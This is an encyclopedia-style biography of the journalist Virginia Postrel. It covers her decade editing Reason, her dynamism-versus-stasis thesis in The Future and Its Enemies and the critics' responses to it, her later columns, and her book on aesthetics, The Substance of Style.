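# Virginia Postrel: Editor of Reason, Columnist, Author and Essayist

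## Education, early reporting and the editorship of Reason, 1978 to 2000

Virginia Postrel (born 1960) is an American journalist and author who writes about commerce, culture and technology. From 1989 to 2000 she edited Reason, a monthly libertarian magazine. Libertarians want to keep government to a minimum in both economic and personal life. Postrel then wrote columns for The New York Times, starting in 2000, and later for The Atlantic, Bloomberg and The Wall Street Journal. She has published four books and is best known for the first, *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998), which classifies political views by their attitude to open-ended change instead of as left or right. Reason's author page, *Virginia Postrel*, lists her as a contributing editor of the magazine Works in Progress and a writer of essays on Substack, and includes a podcast conversation with her from November 2026.

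### Princeton and business reporting

Postrel grew up in Greenville, South Carolina, which she called an "information-scarce environment" in Guy Denton's 2022 profile for The Dispatch, *Does the Future Face New Enemies?* Much of what she knew of the outside world came from newspapers, especially The Wall Street Journal, which her grandmother gave her father a subscription to every Christmas. In 1978 she worked on Democrat Charles Ravenel's campaign against Senator Strom Thurmond. In *The Future and Its Enemies*, a 1999 episode of C-SPAN's author-interview programme Booknotes, she said it was the only political campaign she had ever worked on.

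At Princeton, Postrel planned to study history but disliked her first course and switched to English literature, specialising in Renaissance drama. She also took a good deal of economics and studied moral philosophy under Thomas Nagel, who interested her in David Hume and other thinkers of the eighteenth-century Scottish Enlightenment. She graduated in 1982. *Virginia Postrel*, a page by the literary agency Writers' Representatives, mistakenly calls her a "Princeton-educated economist", but her degree is in English, as the biography on her website states. Her husband, Steven Postrel, is an economist who teaches business strategy.

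Postrel first wanted to edit a magazine in college. Norman Podhoretz's memoir *Making It* describes his climb through literary New York, and most readers take him for a slightly ridiculous schemer. Postrel thought the life looked glamorous and wanted a magazine of her own, one with her opinions rather than those of Commentary, which Podhoretz edited. She decided it should be Reason after reading the February 1981 issue, which carried an investigation of Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, that stood on a chemical dump. Reason's reporter found that the chemical company had tried to keep people from building there and that the local government had taken the land anyway.

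Postrel went into business journalism first because Reason was based in Santa Barbara, far from any normal career path. The Wall Street Journal took her as a summer intern after her third year and hired her for its Philadelphia bureau when she graduated. Two years later she moved to Boston to report for Inc., a business magazine, during the boom in personal computers and the shake-out that followed. In 1986 her husband took a job at the University of California, Los Angeles, just as Reason was moving to the same city, and Marty Zupan, who then ran the magazine, hired her as an assistant editor. In Reason's anniversary oral history, *40 Years of Free Minds and Free Markets*, Tibor Machan, one of the magazine's longtime owners and editors, recalled that her application proposed circulating more opinion pieces to newspapers, though not pieces like his, which she called boring.

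### Reason before and after 1989

Lanny Friedlander, a student at Boston University, started Reason in 1968 as a few typewritten pages. He was a devotee of Ayn Rand, the novelist whose philosophy, Objectivism, defends capitalism on the basis of the individual's right to live for his own sake. By 1970 he had run out of money, and Machan, the engineer Robert Poole and the lawyer Manuel Klausner took over the magazine and its 400 subscribers. In 1978 Poole set up the Reason Foundation, a charity that has published the magazine ever since and also researches privatisation.

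Reason began moving away from Objectivism before Postrel became editor. The Austin Chronicle's *Give Them What They Want* (2004), which credits her with placing the magazine "solidly in the mainstream", is too generous in also crediting her with pulling it away from a fringe that treated Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* as scripture. Poole and his partners had concluded in the 1970s that an openly Objectivist magazine would never have much influence, and when they set up the foundation they resolved to compete with National Review and The Nation. Bill Kauffman, an assistant editor from 1985 to 1988, still found a "Randian/Goldwaterite matrix" when he arrived, a mixture of Rand and Senator Barry Goldwater's small-government conservatism, but he recalled that none of the junior staff were Rand fans.

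In the 1980s, Reason lacked consistency and standing. Postrel admired its early articles on privatisation, which dealt with ideas then close to science fiction, but by her journalistic standards the magazine as a whole was "extremely, to put it kindly, uneven". Eric Marti, its managing editor until 1986, said most people he knew did not consider it quite legitimate.

Postrel became editor in July 1989, aged 29. (The oral history dates her tenure from October 1989 to March 2000, probably based on cover dates.) In a 2018 Reason podcast, she told Nick Gillespie, her successor, that she had wanted the magazine to be "a mainstream intellectual magazine with an unusual point of view". She hired people with newsroom experience, such as Jacob Sullum, paid outside writers more and asked the staff to report long features themselves. She opened a Washington office and started an internship programme,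 hoping that people would leave Reason for jobs at larger publications. She was also a severe editor. Sullum remembered a note on one of his manuscripts warning that anyone who knew the subject would read the passage and think him an idiot.

Rick Henderson, another of her early hires, gave an example of the kind of article she wanted. In 1990 he wrote about Donald Stedman, a Denver chemist who had built a device that measured the exhaust of passing cars. Many thousands of readings showed that about half the pollution came from a tenth of the cars, which were badly maintained but could be of any age. Finding those cars and making their owners repair them would clean the air far more cheaply than burdening every driver. The ABC programme 20/20 took up the story, and Henderson said that the Environmental Protection Agency later accepted remote sensing as part of its approach to testing. The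 article based its case for lighter regulation on a measurement that readers of any politics could check.

The magazine's range of subjects widened too. Postrel's farewell *Editor's Note* lists articles from 1990 alone on the ideology of the green movement (her own essay, from which her first book grew), campus campaigns against date rape and the American Civil Liberties Union's fading interest in free speech. The January 1991 cover story, on the threat of Internet regulation, had to explain what the Internet was. Postrel founded the magazine's website, Reason.com, in 1995. Gillespie, an English PhD she had hired in 1993, wrote a long article in 1999 arguing that American culture was producing more of everything and letting people choose, despite complaints from critics on all sides that it was decaying. A later editor's note in Reason credits the two of them with working culture and technology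 into the magazine's political coverage.

Reason's circulation rose from about 28,000 in 1989 to 55,000 in 1999, by the figures usually quoted. Early in 1999, Postrel gave C-SPAN a range of 50,000 to 55,000. The starting figure is less certain, because Zupan recalled leaving the magazine with a circulation "in the high 30 thousands". If she was right, circulation grew by roughly 30 to 50 percent under Postrel rather than doubling. But Zupan was speaking from memory almost twenty years later and prefaced the number with "I think". The magazine lost money throughout Postrel's editorship, and donations covered the losses, some of them $25 a year and some $25,000. Postrel thought that having so many small sources protected the magazine's independence, though it left her without a rich patron to call when a good writer became available.

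Reason was a finalist for the National Magazine Awards, the industry's highest honours, in three years of Postrel's editorship. The 1993 nomination was for an essay by Edith Efron on the Senate hearings over Clarence Thomas's appointment to the Supreme Court. The 1996 and 1998 nominations were for public interest journalism. Reason had two articles among the finalists in 1998, including Sullum's cover story on doctors who undertreat pain, so Postrel called the magazine a "four-time finalist" in her farewell column.

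James Kelleher wrote the fullest outside assessment from the time, in the Columbia Journalism Review of May–June 1999. He wrote that Reason had "elbowed its way" into national debates such as the one over privatising Social Security, the federal pension system, and had gained "cachet with the Silicon Valley crowd". He also noted its "giddy defenses of popular culture and consumerism". The Austin Chronicle claimed that Reason and the technology magazine Wired had together made libertarianism the default politics of Silicon Valley, but gave no evidence that the magazines had changed minds there. Postrel told C-SPAN that her staff had always puzzled over the link between the magazine's ideas and its many readers in technology. She compared it to an accident of economic history by which Cambodian families came to own most of California's doughnut shops, after one refugee learned the trade in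 Southern California and others learned it from him. Similarly, Reason had some technology readers, so it ran more articles on their concerns, which attracted more such readers.

Postrel judged the decade more harshly than Kelleher did. "I don't think I succeeded," she said in the oral history. She thought she had assembled a good staff and affected a few issues, but that Reason had never become one of the few magazines that serious people felt obliged to read. Her evidence was that neither The New York Times nor The Washington Post had reviewed *The Future and Its Enemies*. Two missing reviews are weak evidence, and Henderson's experience in Washington counts against her view. When he arrived in the early 1990s, he had to explain to congressional offices what Reason was, but within a couple of years he no longer had to.

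Some of the magazine's founders regretted what it had given up to become respectable. Klausner complained that the general press had covered Harry Browne, the Libertarian Party's 1996 presidential candidate, more sympathetically than Reason had, and thought an ideological magazine "should know who our friends are". Postrel did not want to give the party that kind of support, and in an October 1996 column she wrote of its "fantasies of revolution".

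Postrel stepped down in January 2000, as she turned 40, to write full-time, but stayed on the masthead as editor-at-large. Gillespie took over with the April issue.

### Two kinds of libertarian

Postrel's quarrel with Klausner was partly about what a libertarian is. She set out her side seven years after leaving, in *An 18th-Century Brain in a 21st-Century Head* (2007). The essay appeared in Cato Unbound, the online debate journal of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation in Washington. A history of the libertarian movement by Brian Doherty, whom she had hired at Reason in 1994, prompted the essay.

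She describes American libertarianism as a mixture of four traditions. Two are cultural, and she takes them from the historian David Hackett Fischer: a Southern insistence on being left alone on one's own land, and a milder Midwestern attitude of live and let live. The other two are intellectual, and the essay is mainly about how they differ.

One libertarian tradition starts from a first principle, usually that each person owns himself or that nobody may start the use of force, and deduces policy from it. Postrel associates it with Rand and the economist Murray Rothbard. On this view, taxation is theft because it takes property by force, and no study of what the money buys can change that conclusion. She likens this kind of political philosophy to simple algebra. The other tradition asks what happens when a rule is in place and revises its theories accordingly. She traces it from Adam Smith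 and Hume to the economists Friedrich Hayek, Milton Friedman and Ronald Coase. Coase told Reason in 1997 that he was perhaps not a libertarian, because he did not start from rights but asked, "What are the rights which produce certain results?" He had found that most regulation made things worse, but would not say in advance that all of it must.

Postrel sides with Coase for two main reasons. She argues that the deductive method describes a finished free society, which a country either has or lacks, so it offers little guidance to anyone who has to improve an existing society step by step. She also credits the empirical tradition with most of the movement's victories, in both persuasion and policy. She writes that a definition strict enough to satisfy the deductive school is "useless" and would exclude Hayek as well as Friedman, who proposed a negative income tax (a cash payment from the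 state to people on low incomes).

Accounts from her old colleagues qualify the claim about victories. The deductive tradition may have won few changes in the law, but it recruited some of the people who won them. Poole did the kind of work she praises, on airline deregulation and privatisation, yet he said in the Reason oral history that reading Rand when young had inspired both the magazine and the foundation. Doherty made a similar point in the exchange that followed, which Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* reprints. Charles and David Koch, who became the movement's major funders, had studied under Robert LeFevre, an eccentric who rejected even retaliatory force.

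Doherty and the Cato scholar Tom Palmer also objected to the argument itself. Palmer thought she had overlooked principles that come from experience, since nobody needs a new study to know that price controls cause shortages, or to decide whether a government may persecute a harmless minority. Postrel agreed, replying that many libertarian principles are "heuristics derived from centuries of experience". She added that she valued freedom for its own sake and counted a loss of liberty among the consequences of a policy. Her position therefore differed little from Palmer's. Doherty's objection is harder to answer. He doubted that anyone could judge consequences without a prior view of what people may rightly do to one another, and if liberty is one consequence among several, someone has to decide how much liberty a given gain in health or income is worth. Postrel did not offer a general answer.

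She gave an example in which the two methods lead to different conclusions. She wrote that many libertarians, herself included, could live with a plain cash payment to each uninsured person, "coercive though it might be". National health insurance worried her far more because of what it might do to patients' choices and to medical innovation. Someone who reasons only from the premise that taxation is theft would consider both schemes wrong for the same reason.

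Postrel calls the broader tradition classical liberalism, the line of thought from Smith and Hume that favours markets, individual liberty and limited government. The adjective is necessary in the United States, where "liberal" alone has come to mean someone on the left who supports an active state. Classical liberals and libertarians will often vote the same way, but classical liberals can accept some taxation and public provision without feeling that they have betrayed a principle. Postrel includes learning and social mobility among the tradition's aims, alongside liberty.

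Postrel's choice of political label changed more than her opinions did. In 1999 she told C-SPAN that she would call herself a "classical liberal, or libertarian". She had been a registered Republican until 1996 and an independent since. In the 2007 essay she was still arguing for a definition of "libertarian" broad enough to include Hayek. By 2022 she had given up, and told The Dispatch that "we lost, they won the word". In her account, "they" were the heirs of Rand and Rothbard, whose libertarianism is "defined primarily by its opposition to the state". She thought the outcome had become obvious once some libertarians joined Donald Trump's movement, which she saw as being against things and not for anything. She had explained on C-SPAN that Hayek also had trouble choosing a label. He found "libertarian" clumsy, could not call himself a liberal in America without being misunderstood, and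 settled on "Old Whig".

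## The Future and Its Enemies: the argument and its critics

Postrel's first book grew out of two essays she published in April 1990, the month of Earth Day's twentieth anniversary. In *The Green Road to Serfdom*, written for Reason, she examined green theorists' ideas of a good society rather than the usual questions about air pollution. The title plays on *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek's 1944 warning that central planning leads to tyranny. Behind the ordinary wish for clean air and pretty places to hike, she found an ideology whose "core value is stasis", in which human activity hardly alters the earth and society hardly changes. E. F. Schumacher, whose *Small Is Beautiful* was a bestseller in the 1970s, had written fondly of times when most people were "relatively immobile". Postrel countered by citing the physicist and novelist C. P. Snow, who observed that the poor had left the land for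 the factories wherever they could.

The essay is a polemic, and its evidence is mostly quotations from the movement's radicals. Postrel granted that greens quarrelled among themselves and that few readers of green magazines wanted to be subsistence farmers, but she ended by writing that the greens needed only "an opportunity and a Lenin". In *Defending Dynamism and Getting Stuff Done* (2022), she admitted that her book had failed to anticipate a split between environmentalists who want new technology to solve climate change and those who, in her view, use it as an excuse to promote stasis. That split implies that stasis was never the core value of all environmentalists.

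In the other essay, *The Ideology Shuffle*, Postrel (1990) expanded a complaint about greens into a theory of politics. She argued in The Washington Post that a new division between supporters of "economic dynamism" and "advocates of stasis" was replacing the one between left and right. She predicted that it would shape the coming decade's fights over trade, immigration, urban growth and the environment. As evidence, she cited some unlikely friendships. The staff of Chronicles, a magazine of the traditionalist right, had held a picnic for Jeremy Rifkin, a left-wing campaigner against new technologies. Jesse Jackson, on the left of the Democratic Party, had praised the financier Michael Milken.

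Trade and immigration did become national disputes in the 1990s. She also forecast that dynamism would do far better than stasis with voters. That looked doubtful even then, because she reported in the same essay that Californians had approved 70 percent of recent local growth-control measures. Thirty-five years later she told Kabaservice (2025), in *The libertarian prophet of the abundance movement, with Virginia Postrel*, that the state's anti-growth movement had "succeeded magnificently".

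### Dynamists, reactionaries and technocrats

Postrel started work on the book in 1995, and the Free Press published it in late 1998. The title, her husband's idea, alludes to Karl Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies*. She uses "dynamism" to mean accepting open-ended change that comes from decentralised trial and error, and "stasis" to mean the wish to prevent change or direct it to a chosen end. She calls people who want this "stasists".

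The 1990 essays had only these two camps, but in the book Postrel divided the stasists into reactionaries and technocrats. Reactionaries chiefly value stability and want to keep or restore a settled way of life, which may be the 1950s, the Middle Ages or a past that never existed. Technocrats chiefly value control. They like progress and technology but want both to follow a plan. *Progress and Its Enemies* (2024) explains that they may want a great deal of growth, as long as it comes by a known and predictable process. Postrel's example on C-SPAN was President Bill Clinton, who had campaigned on building a bridge to the twenty-first century. A bridge connects two known points, and someone has to design it before anyone can cross. She treated Vice President Al Gore's "information superhighway" as the same kind of thinking.

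In *Can Liberalism Make Peace Between the Future and Its Enemies?*, a 2022 interview with The UnPopulist, Postrel traced technocracy to the railroads and giant manufacturers of the second industrial revolution. Central management had worked inside those firms, so reformers concluded that it would work for a whole country. She said that most technocrats have no theory and simply think it common sense that somebody should be in charge, prohibit what is dangerous and subsidise what is good. Because technocrats are so numerous, reactionaries and dynamists both need them as allies, and the technocrats often decide which side wins.

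The line cuts across left and right because people can want the same restriction for different reasons. Pat Buchanan, the nationalist conservative, once hosted Rifkin on the television debate programme Crossfire, and the two agreed throughout that the dynamic economy was dangerous. Buchanan also opposed free trade alongside Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate and critic of corporations, and Ross Perot, the businessman who ran for president in 1992 and 1996. In Reason's *Dynamic Tension* (1992), Postrel suggested that such alliances change their members' politics. In her account, Buchanan began with cultural stasis and moved to economic protectionism as he looked for allies, while the Republican Jack Kemp began with economic dynamism and came to advocate social tolerance.

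The subdivisions are harder to apply than the main division. The book places Perot among the technocrats with Gore, but one reviewer listed him as a reactionary, and his opposition to trade agreements fits either description. Daniel Casse, reviewing the book in Commentary, called the alliances "temporary and tactical". He was partly right. The Sierra Club, an environmental group that had joined conservatives against immigration, later dropped that cause, as Postrel acknowledged to Kabaservice. But opposition to trade still unites nationalists with critics of corporations.

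### Why a plan is supposed to lose

The case for dynamism rests on Hayek's claim that useful knowledge is scattered among millions of people. On C-SPAN, Postrel compared knowledge to a spreading elm, with a modest trunk of things everybody knows and most of the tree out in the branches. She said planners imagine it as a palm, with a thick trunk of shared knowledge and a few fronds of detail at the top. Much of what people know never gets into words. She could recognise a good Reason article, for instance, but only partly explain what made it good.

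One of the book's cases is the V-chip, a device that would let parents block television programmes by their rating. During the debate over television violence, everyone in Congress used the same example to explain that they wanted to keep children from films like *Terminator 2*, not from *Schindler's List*. *Schindler's List* then became the first programme on network television with an M rating, which would have triggered the block, and a congressman denounced the network for showing it. The ratings had no way to make a distinction that most people in the debate thought obvious and some parents would have rejected. Internet filters, which developed without a mandate, gave parents several standards to choose from.

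When knowledge is scattered among many people, a planner has to choose before most of the relevant facts can reach him. People who try things separately each use what they know, and their results produce information that nobody had before. Hayek called the pattern that emerges from these separate choices, without a designer, spontaneous order. Postrel took from the engineer Henry Petroski the idea that faults show up in use, so every product creates demand for a better one. She took from the economist Paul Romer the point that existing materials and ideas can combine in practically endless ways, far too many for one office to search.

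Postrel's most cheerful example is beach volleyball. Newt Gingrich, the Speaker of the House, praised it at the 1996 Republican convention as something no bureaucrat would have planned, and commentators of both parties thought he had gone mad. Postrel argued that he was right, since a sizeable industry had grown where no planner would have looked. The example shows that unplanned things can flourish, but showing that trial and error works better than planning would require counting the failures of both. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, from whom Postrel borrowed a good deal, stated the claim more carefully, saying that defenders of free markets and free science think their results are better on average but cannot say in advance what those results will be.

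### The five dynamist rules

Dynamism needs laws and institutions that leave room for experiment and correction. Postrel looked for features common to markets, science, adaptable buildings and computer programs that imitate evolution, and arrived at five rules. The chapter on them was the longest in the book and the hardest to write.

1. Let individuals and groups act on their own knowledge. In the 1940s American catalogue companies asked the government for standard clothing sizes and got them, but compliance was voluntary and brands soon went their own way. Bodies of the same height and weight differ in proportion, so shoppers do better when each brand cuts for a different figure.
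2. Apply rules to simple, generic units and let people combine them freely. Many zoning and building codes treat homes and offices as separate categories, which causes trouble for anyone who wants to work where they live.
3. Let people make commitments that others can understand, trust and enforce. Where courts do not work, as in much of the former Soviet Union, people do business only with relatives and old acquaintances, and the economy stays small.
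4. Protect criticism, competition and feedback. A magazine can test a product and report that it falls apart. A rival can make the same criticism by selling a better one.
5. Keep the general framework simple, so that people can create narrower rules inside it and those rules can compete. McDonald's does not want its franchisees to experiment with the french fries, while the restaurant down the road may have a chef who cooks something different every night.

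Because of the fifth rule, a dynamist can approve of some very rigid institutions. Postrel does not mind if people buy houses in a planned community with rules about what colour to paint the door, provided they chose it and can leave. Leaving is much harder when the same rules cover a whole city. The third and fifth rules also protect people who want to settle down and keep their own part of the world as it is, so it is a misreading, though a common one, that she thinks all change is good.

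### Earthquakes and winters

Postrel compared Silicon Valley with Boston in *Resilience vs. Anticipation*, a 1997 article for the business magazine Forbes ASAP. A blog post, *resilience vs anticipation* (2007), reproduces long extracts from it. The terms in the title come from Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* (1988). Anticipation means predicting dangers and preventing them before they do damage, for example by banning a risky drug. Wildavsky called it "a mode of control by a central mind". Resilience is the ability to cope with unexpected dangers once they have appeared, for example by having an industry that can quickly develop drugs for new diseases.

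Postrel thought Boston and Silicon Valley did business the way they prepared for natural hazards. Boston's winter comes every year, so schools schedule snow days and people own boots. Silicon Valley has lovely weather but unpredictable earthquakes, so its people need general skills, spare resources and neighbours who will help. In business, Bostonians tried to imagine everything that might go wrong and fix it first, while Californians tried things, dealt with problems as they arose and abandoned projects that failed. She did not promise that resilience would save any particular company, but she expected a failed company's engineers and capital to move quickly to something better.

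That argument is good when nobody can list the dangers beforehand. Money for prevention then goes to the wrong threats, and bans stop experiments that might have revealed the real ones. Small failures are also worth having if they come early and the people involved can try again, as when a start-up runs out of money.

A reader of the blog post objected that strong earthquakes kill few people in California because its building codes plan for them, while the Armenian earthquake of 1988 killed tens of thousands. The objection is correct. Engineers cannot predict when an earthquake will happen, but they know what shaking does to a badly built wall, and the people it kills cannot learn from the mistake. The helpful neighbours in Postrel's account are alive partly because someone planned for earthquakes.

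Wildavsky had recognised this limit himself, writing with Weiner in *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978) that anticipation becomes necessary when "the slightest error could ramify throughout the system to cause catastrophe". It also matters who bears the consequences of an error. In *Trial and Error or Planning*, Kling quotes the science-fiction writer David Brin, who says software firms in the East tested so thoroughly because they sold to banks and governments, and a bank does not want its cash machines dispensing money into the street. On Brin's account, the two regions differed because their customers did, and each had a sensible approach to its own mistakes.

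Postrel's five rules can accommodate a building code, especially one that specifies the force a structure must withstand and leaves the design to the builder. But somebody has to decide beforehand which harms are too large or permanent to learn from, and the rules give little help with that.

### What the critics said

The book quickly won admirers. John Tierney used it in his New York Times column in January 1999 to explain why New York had become so hard to build in. He called Robert Moses, who had driven highways through the city's neighbourhoods, "the ultimate stasist technocrat", and described the preservation rules that followed Moses as another form of stasis. Postrel's scheme was useful here because it grouped a planner with the people who had stopped his successors. In The Washington Post, James Glassman called the book "brilliant", though he was hardly neutral. Postrel had interviewed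 him for it, and she told C-SPAN that he had joined the Reason Foundation's board essentially because of it.

By November 1999 the book had what Vanity Fair called "demi-cult status" in the technology industry. The magazine named Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, and Bob Metcalfe, a co-inventor of the Ethernet networking standard, as admirers. This is evidence that the book had a following among people who already lived by experiment, but it doesn't show that the book changed what they did.

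Alan Wolfe, a sociologist writing in The New Republic, enjoyed the book but thought its examples from nature and technology were "all metaphors" that did not add up to a political agenda. The objection has force because a programmer who simulates evolution has already decided what counts as a good result, whereas citizens disagree about that. Wolfe went too far if he meant that Postrel had no programme, since her rules have clear consequences for zoning, contracts and free speech. They settle much less about money and property. She told The Dispatch in 2022 that the book does not prescribe a view on redistribution in general, or on intellectual property, where rewarding creators conflicts with letting others recombine their work. She also regretted not having distinguished dynamism from libertarianism at greater length.

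James Ceaser, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, reviewed the book for The Weekly Standard in *Forward to the Future*, now on the Washington Examiner's website. He noted that libertarians treat individual liberty as the highest end, while for a dynamist it "seems to be primarily a means", justified by the progress it brings. He also thought Postrel had neglected the founders of free societies, who used some knowledge of the whole political order to build the institutions within which other things could grow. She mentioned these "architects" only in passing.

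Postrel later largely conceded the point about liberty when she told Kabaservice that dynamism is a liberalism that "centers learning" and ranks justice and freedom after it, though it values both. This ranking makes dynamism a distinct position and helps to answer Casse's other complaint, that she had merely repackaged libertarianism. It does not explain what a dynamist should do when learning and liberty conflict. The New York Times columnist Ross Douthat raised such a case in 2022, when he wrote that an extreme dynamist might prefer a monarchy that protected innovation to a democracy that discouraged it. Postrel quoted the passage and called his column a good analysis. She added only that dynamism also needs criticism and competition, a condition a monarch could meet by allowing both.

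She has a better reply about the architects. Her fifth rule requires a framework, and she told The UnPopulist that its fundamental rules should be simple, broadly applicable and slow to change, like a constitution. Writing such rules requires far less knowledge than planning an economy, but the writers still need some idea of what the rules are for, so a weaker form of Ceaser's objection still holds.

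Ceaser's forecast was also more accurate in the short run. He expected that Americans would still be arguing about justice in ten years and that their main troubles would come from a hostile foreign power. By Postrel's account, public attention turned to foreign policy after the September 2001 attacks and her ideas "went dormant".

### People who lose by change

Postrel told The Dispatch that she now had a more nuanced view of the damage dynamism can do to the people it displaces and the communities it breaks up. "I'm trying to think of how you deal with that," she said. She still believed that an open society creates far more opportunities than it destroys, and that families and communities re-form in new shapes.

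The hardest case she has discussed is the Luddites, the English weavers who smashed power looms in the early nineteenth century. She told The UnPopulist that they had a real grievance. Mechanical spinning had made hand weavers prosperous by giving them plenty of thread, and a generation later the power loom took their work away, at a time when losing a job could mean one's children starved. Their descendants are much better off. Postrel said she did not know what she would have prescribed except to let the looms go ahead. She thought a richer society can ease such changes with redistribution and help people with the cost of moving to places that have work.

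These remedies are reasonable, but they come from outside the theory. Trial and error may show which kind of help works best, but not how much the people who gain from a new machine owe to those it ruins. That is one of the questions of justice that Ceaser said politics would keep returning to.

Despite this concession, Postrel argues that stasis can hurt even the people who want it. Her example is Los Angeles, where she lives. Homeowners there have used their many ways of blocking new building to keep their neighbourhoods the same. Houses became so expensive that the homeowners' grown children had to leave, and some homeowners now have grandchildren as far away as Texas.

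## Columns from 2000 to 2022 and the books on style, glamour and textiles

After stepping down as editor of Reason in January 2000, Postrel made her living mainly as a freelance columnist. She wrote three more books over the next twenty years, and some of their subjects first appeared in her columns.

### A freelance columnist

"Economic Scene" was an economics column that ran every Thursday in the business section of The New York Times. Varian (2004) explained in *How to Make a Scene* that Postrel wrote it every four weeks, taking turns with the economists Alan Krueger and Hal Varian and the journalist Jeff Madrick. The earliest column in *Articles 2000*, a list on her website, dates from 23 March 2000 and is about what makes a film a hit. In the following months Postrel wrote about income inequality, competition among churches, and local rules against porch furniture and buildings that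 the neighbours found ugly.

In December 2000 she started a blog, The Scene, on her first book's website, dynamist.com. Most blogs then were about technology, and hers was among the first by a political journalist. Marc Fisher wrote in the Princeton Alumni Weekly in 2005 that her Reason column had mostly reached people who already agreed with her, while the blog also drew readers from "another ideological planet". By then she had cut back on blogging because it left too little time for her other work.

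Postrel left the Times in March 2006 for The Atlantic, where she was a contributing editor and wrote a column called "Commerce and Culture" until 2009. She began a column of the same name in The Wall Street Journal in 2011. That May she also became a founding columnist of Bloomberg View (later Bloomberg Opinion), the new opinion section of Bloomberg News. She wrote for it until 2022, with a year's leave from autumn 2018. Her Bloomberg columns won her the 2011 Bastiat Prize, for journalism that supports the institutions of a free society. *About* mentions the prize but not that she shared it with Tom Easton of The Economist.

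Postrel had been self-employed since 2000 except for her three years at The Atlantic, she told Lindsey (2026) in *Everyday ambition, everyday abundance, with Virginia Postrel*, a podcast for the Niskanen Center, a Washington research organisation. The magazine paid her a half-time salary and provided excellent health insurance, which she needed because she had cancer in those years. She said self-employment "doesn't feel free" because a freelancer always has to worry about who will take the next piece. She thought the internet was wonderful, but said it had "wreaked havoc with my income".

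She counted herself lucky to have spent years at Bloomberg, which subsidised its opinion section with profits from its terminals, the data service it sells to financial firms. Readers had also paid only part of the cost of publishing her arguments for markets at Reason, where donors covered the losses. She stayed at these two publications longer than anywhere else.

### From a steel box to a port lease

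Postrel's last Times column, *The Container That Changed the World* (2006), appeared exactly six years after the first one on her list. It is a good example of how she drew policy conclusions from research, in this case *The Box*, a new history of the shipping container by the economist Marc Levinson, whom she also interviewed.

She began with news of a political row over a Dubai-owned company's plan to run terminals at six American ports. She then went back fifty years, to the first container ship. Until then, dockworkers had to move every box and barrel between truck, ship and train, and this handling could easily account for half the cost of shipping. Goods waited in warehouses, where some disappeared. Whiskey was one of the first products to travel by container because people stole so much of it.

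Malcom McLean, who owned a trucking company in North Carolina, saw that customers did not care whether their goods went by land or sea as long as they arrived cheaply and on time. A box the size of a truck trailer could pass from one vehicle to the next without anyone unpacking it. The idea was simple, but putting it into practice took years of trial and error. Shippers and carriers had to agree on standard sizes, and ports needed new cranes, stronger wharves and new deals with their unions. McLean bought fast ships that burned a lot of fuel just before the 1973 oil crisis, and slow, economical ones just as fuel prices fell.

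Consumers gained lower prices and more variety. Many dockworkers' skills became obsolete. London and Liverpool declined as ports, while Felixstowe, a tiny town, came to handle 40 percent of Britain's container traffic.

Postrel concluded that leasing terminals to private operators made sense. Containers travel so easily overland that Seattle can take business from Oakland, and ports have to keep investing as ships get bigger. A city that pays for a new terminal cannot be sure the shipping lines will stay. A private operator with terminals in many places can spread that risk, and it has no reason to overbuild in the hope of creating local jobs.

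That explains why a port might want an outside operator, but it does not settle the dispute she started with. Critics of the deal objected that a foreign government owned the company, and a state-owned company may not have the same incentives as the private operators she described.

The column also left out much of the story. In *The Box that Changed the World*, a post on her blog, Postrel wrote that containers first spread through gaps in the rigid regulations of the 1960s, and that today's door-to-door service became possible only after the government deregulated trucking and rail in the 1970s and shipping rates in 1984. (The main laws deregulating trucking and rail date from 1980.) The omission matters because deregulation made the container's success partly the work of legislators, not only of entrepreneurs like McLean.

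"In Praise of Chain Stores", a column that drew wide notice when The Atlantic published it in December 2006, argued that chains do not destroy a town's character, which comes from its landscape, weather and culture. It also argued that chains bring people in ordinary towns goods that only big cities used to have. In columns on copyright, Postrel argued that Congress's repeated extensions reward the owners of old works without encouraging new ones, and in 2014 she defended scanning library books because it helps readers find forgotten titles.

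She also wants to change the federal law against paying organ donors, which she blames for a shortage of kidneys. She donated a kidney to the psychiatrist Sally Satel in March 2006, without payment. When the chairman of the National Kidney Foundation called payment an affront to past donors, she replied that donors do not give organs to feel morally superior.

### The Substance of Style

In July 2001 Postrel asked in her Times column how much good looks can do for a product. Apple had just cancelled its beautiful Power Mac G4 Cube, barely a year after introducing it. In her second book, *The Substance of Style*, which HarperCollins published in September 2003, she argues that the "look and feel" of people, places and things has become an important source of economic value. In *Postrel, Virginia*, an interview for the website of the management writer Tom Peters, she defined aesthetics as communication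 through the senses, without words. In printed text, for example, aesthetics is the shape and colour of the letters, not what they spell.

Her best-known example is the toilet brush, which, according to The Austin Chronicle, every reviewer mentioned. Toilet brushes had long been purely functional, but by 2003 shops sold them in many designs. Postrel argued that nobody buys a toilet brush to impress the neighbours, so someone who pays $12 for a nice one instead of $4 for a plain one must simply enjoy it. She was answering critics who thought people buy attractive things for status or because advertisers manipulate them.

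Her interviewer objected that visitors use the guest bathroom. Postrel admitted that the question was empirical, but pointed out that a single shop offers several styles at about the same price, so choosing one over another does not advertise wealth. It could still advertise taste. Later in the interview she said that matching one's appearance to one's identity was a harder form of competition than keeping up with the Joneses, which brings back some of the rivalry that her toilet brush example was meant to exclude.

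Postrel explained the spread of design in the 1990s by asking what people gave up to get it. In the 1950s many American families were getting a house and a yard for the first time, and they cared more about having them than about how they looked. Mass production also favoured bland design, because anything distinctive enough to delight some buyers would put off others. Computers and better distribution later made it practical to sell many versions, so each could be bolder. By then most goods also worked well and cost little, and a little extra money spent on appearance could give more pleasure than the same amount spent on function. People's expectations rose too. A suburban family that had been happy with Pizza Hut in the 1970s could now go to California Pizza Kitchen for better food in a more carefully designed room.

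Tom Carson, reviewing the book in The Atlantic, called it "brightly argued, maddeningly blinkered" and objected that its argument applied only to people with money to spare. Postrel took this well, and in *THE REVIEW BIZ* recommended the review to her blog's readers as a guide to what the book was about. Her own reasoning about trade-offs partly supports him, since a prettier brush does little for someone who cannot pay the rent. But poor people care about appearance too. The book's preface describes the return of beauty salons and nail polish to Afghanistan after the fall of the Taliban. Income limits people's choices more than it limits their wish for attractive things, and at $12 most American households can afford some of that choice.

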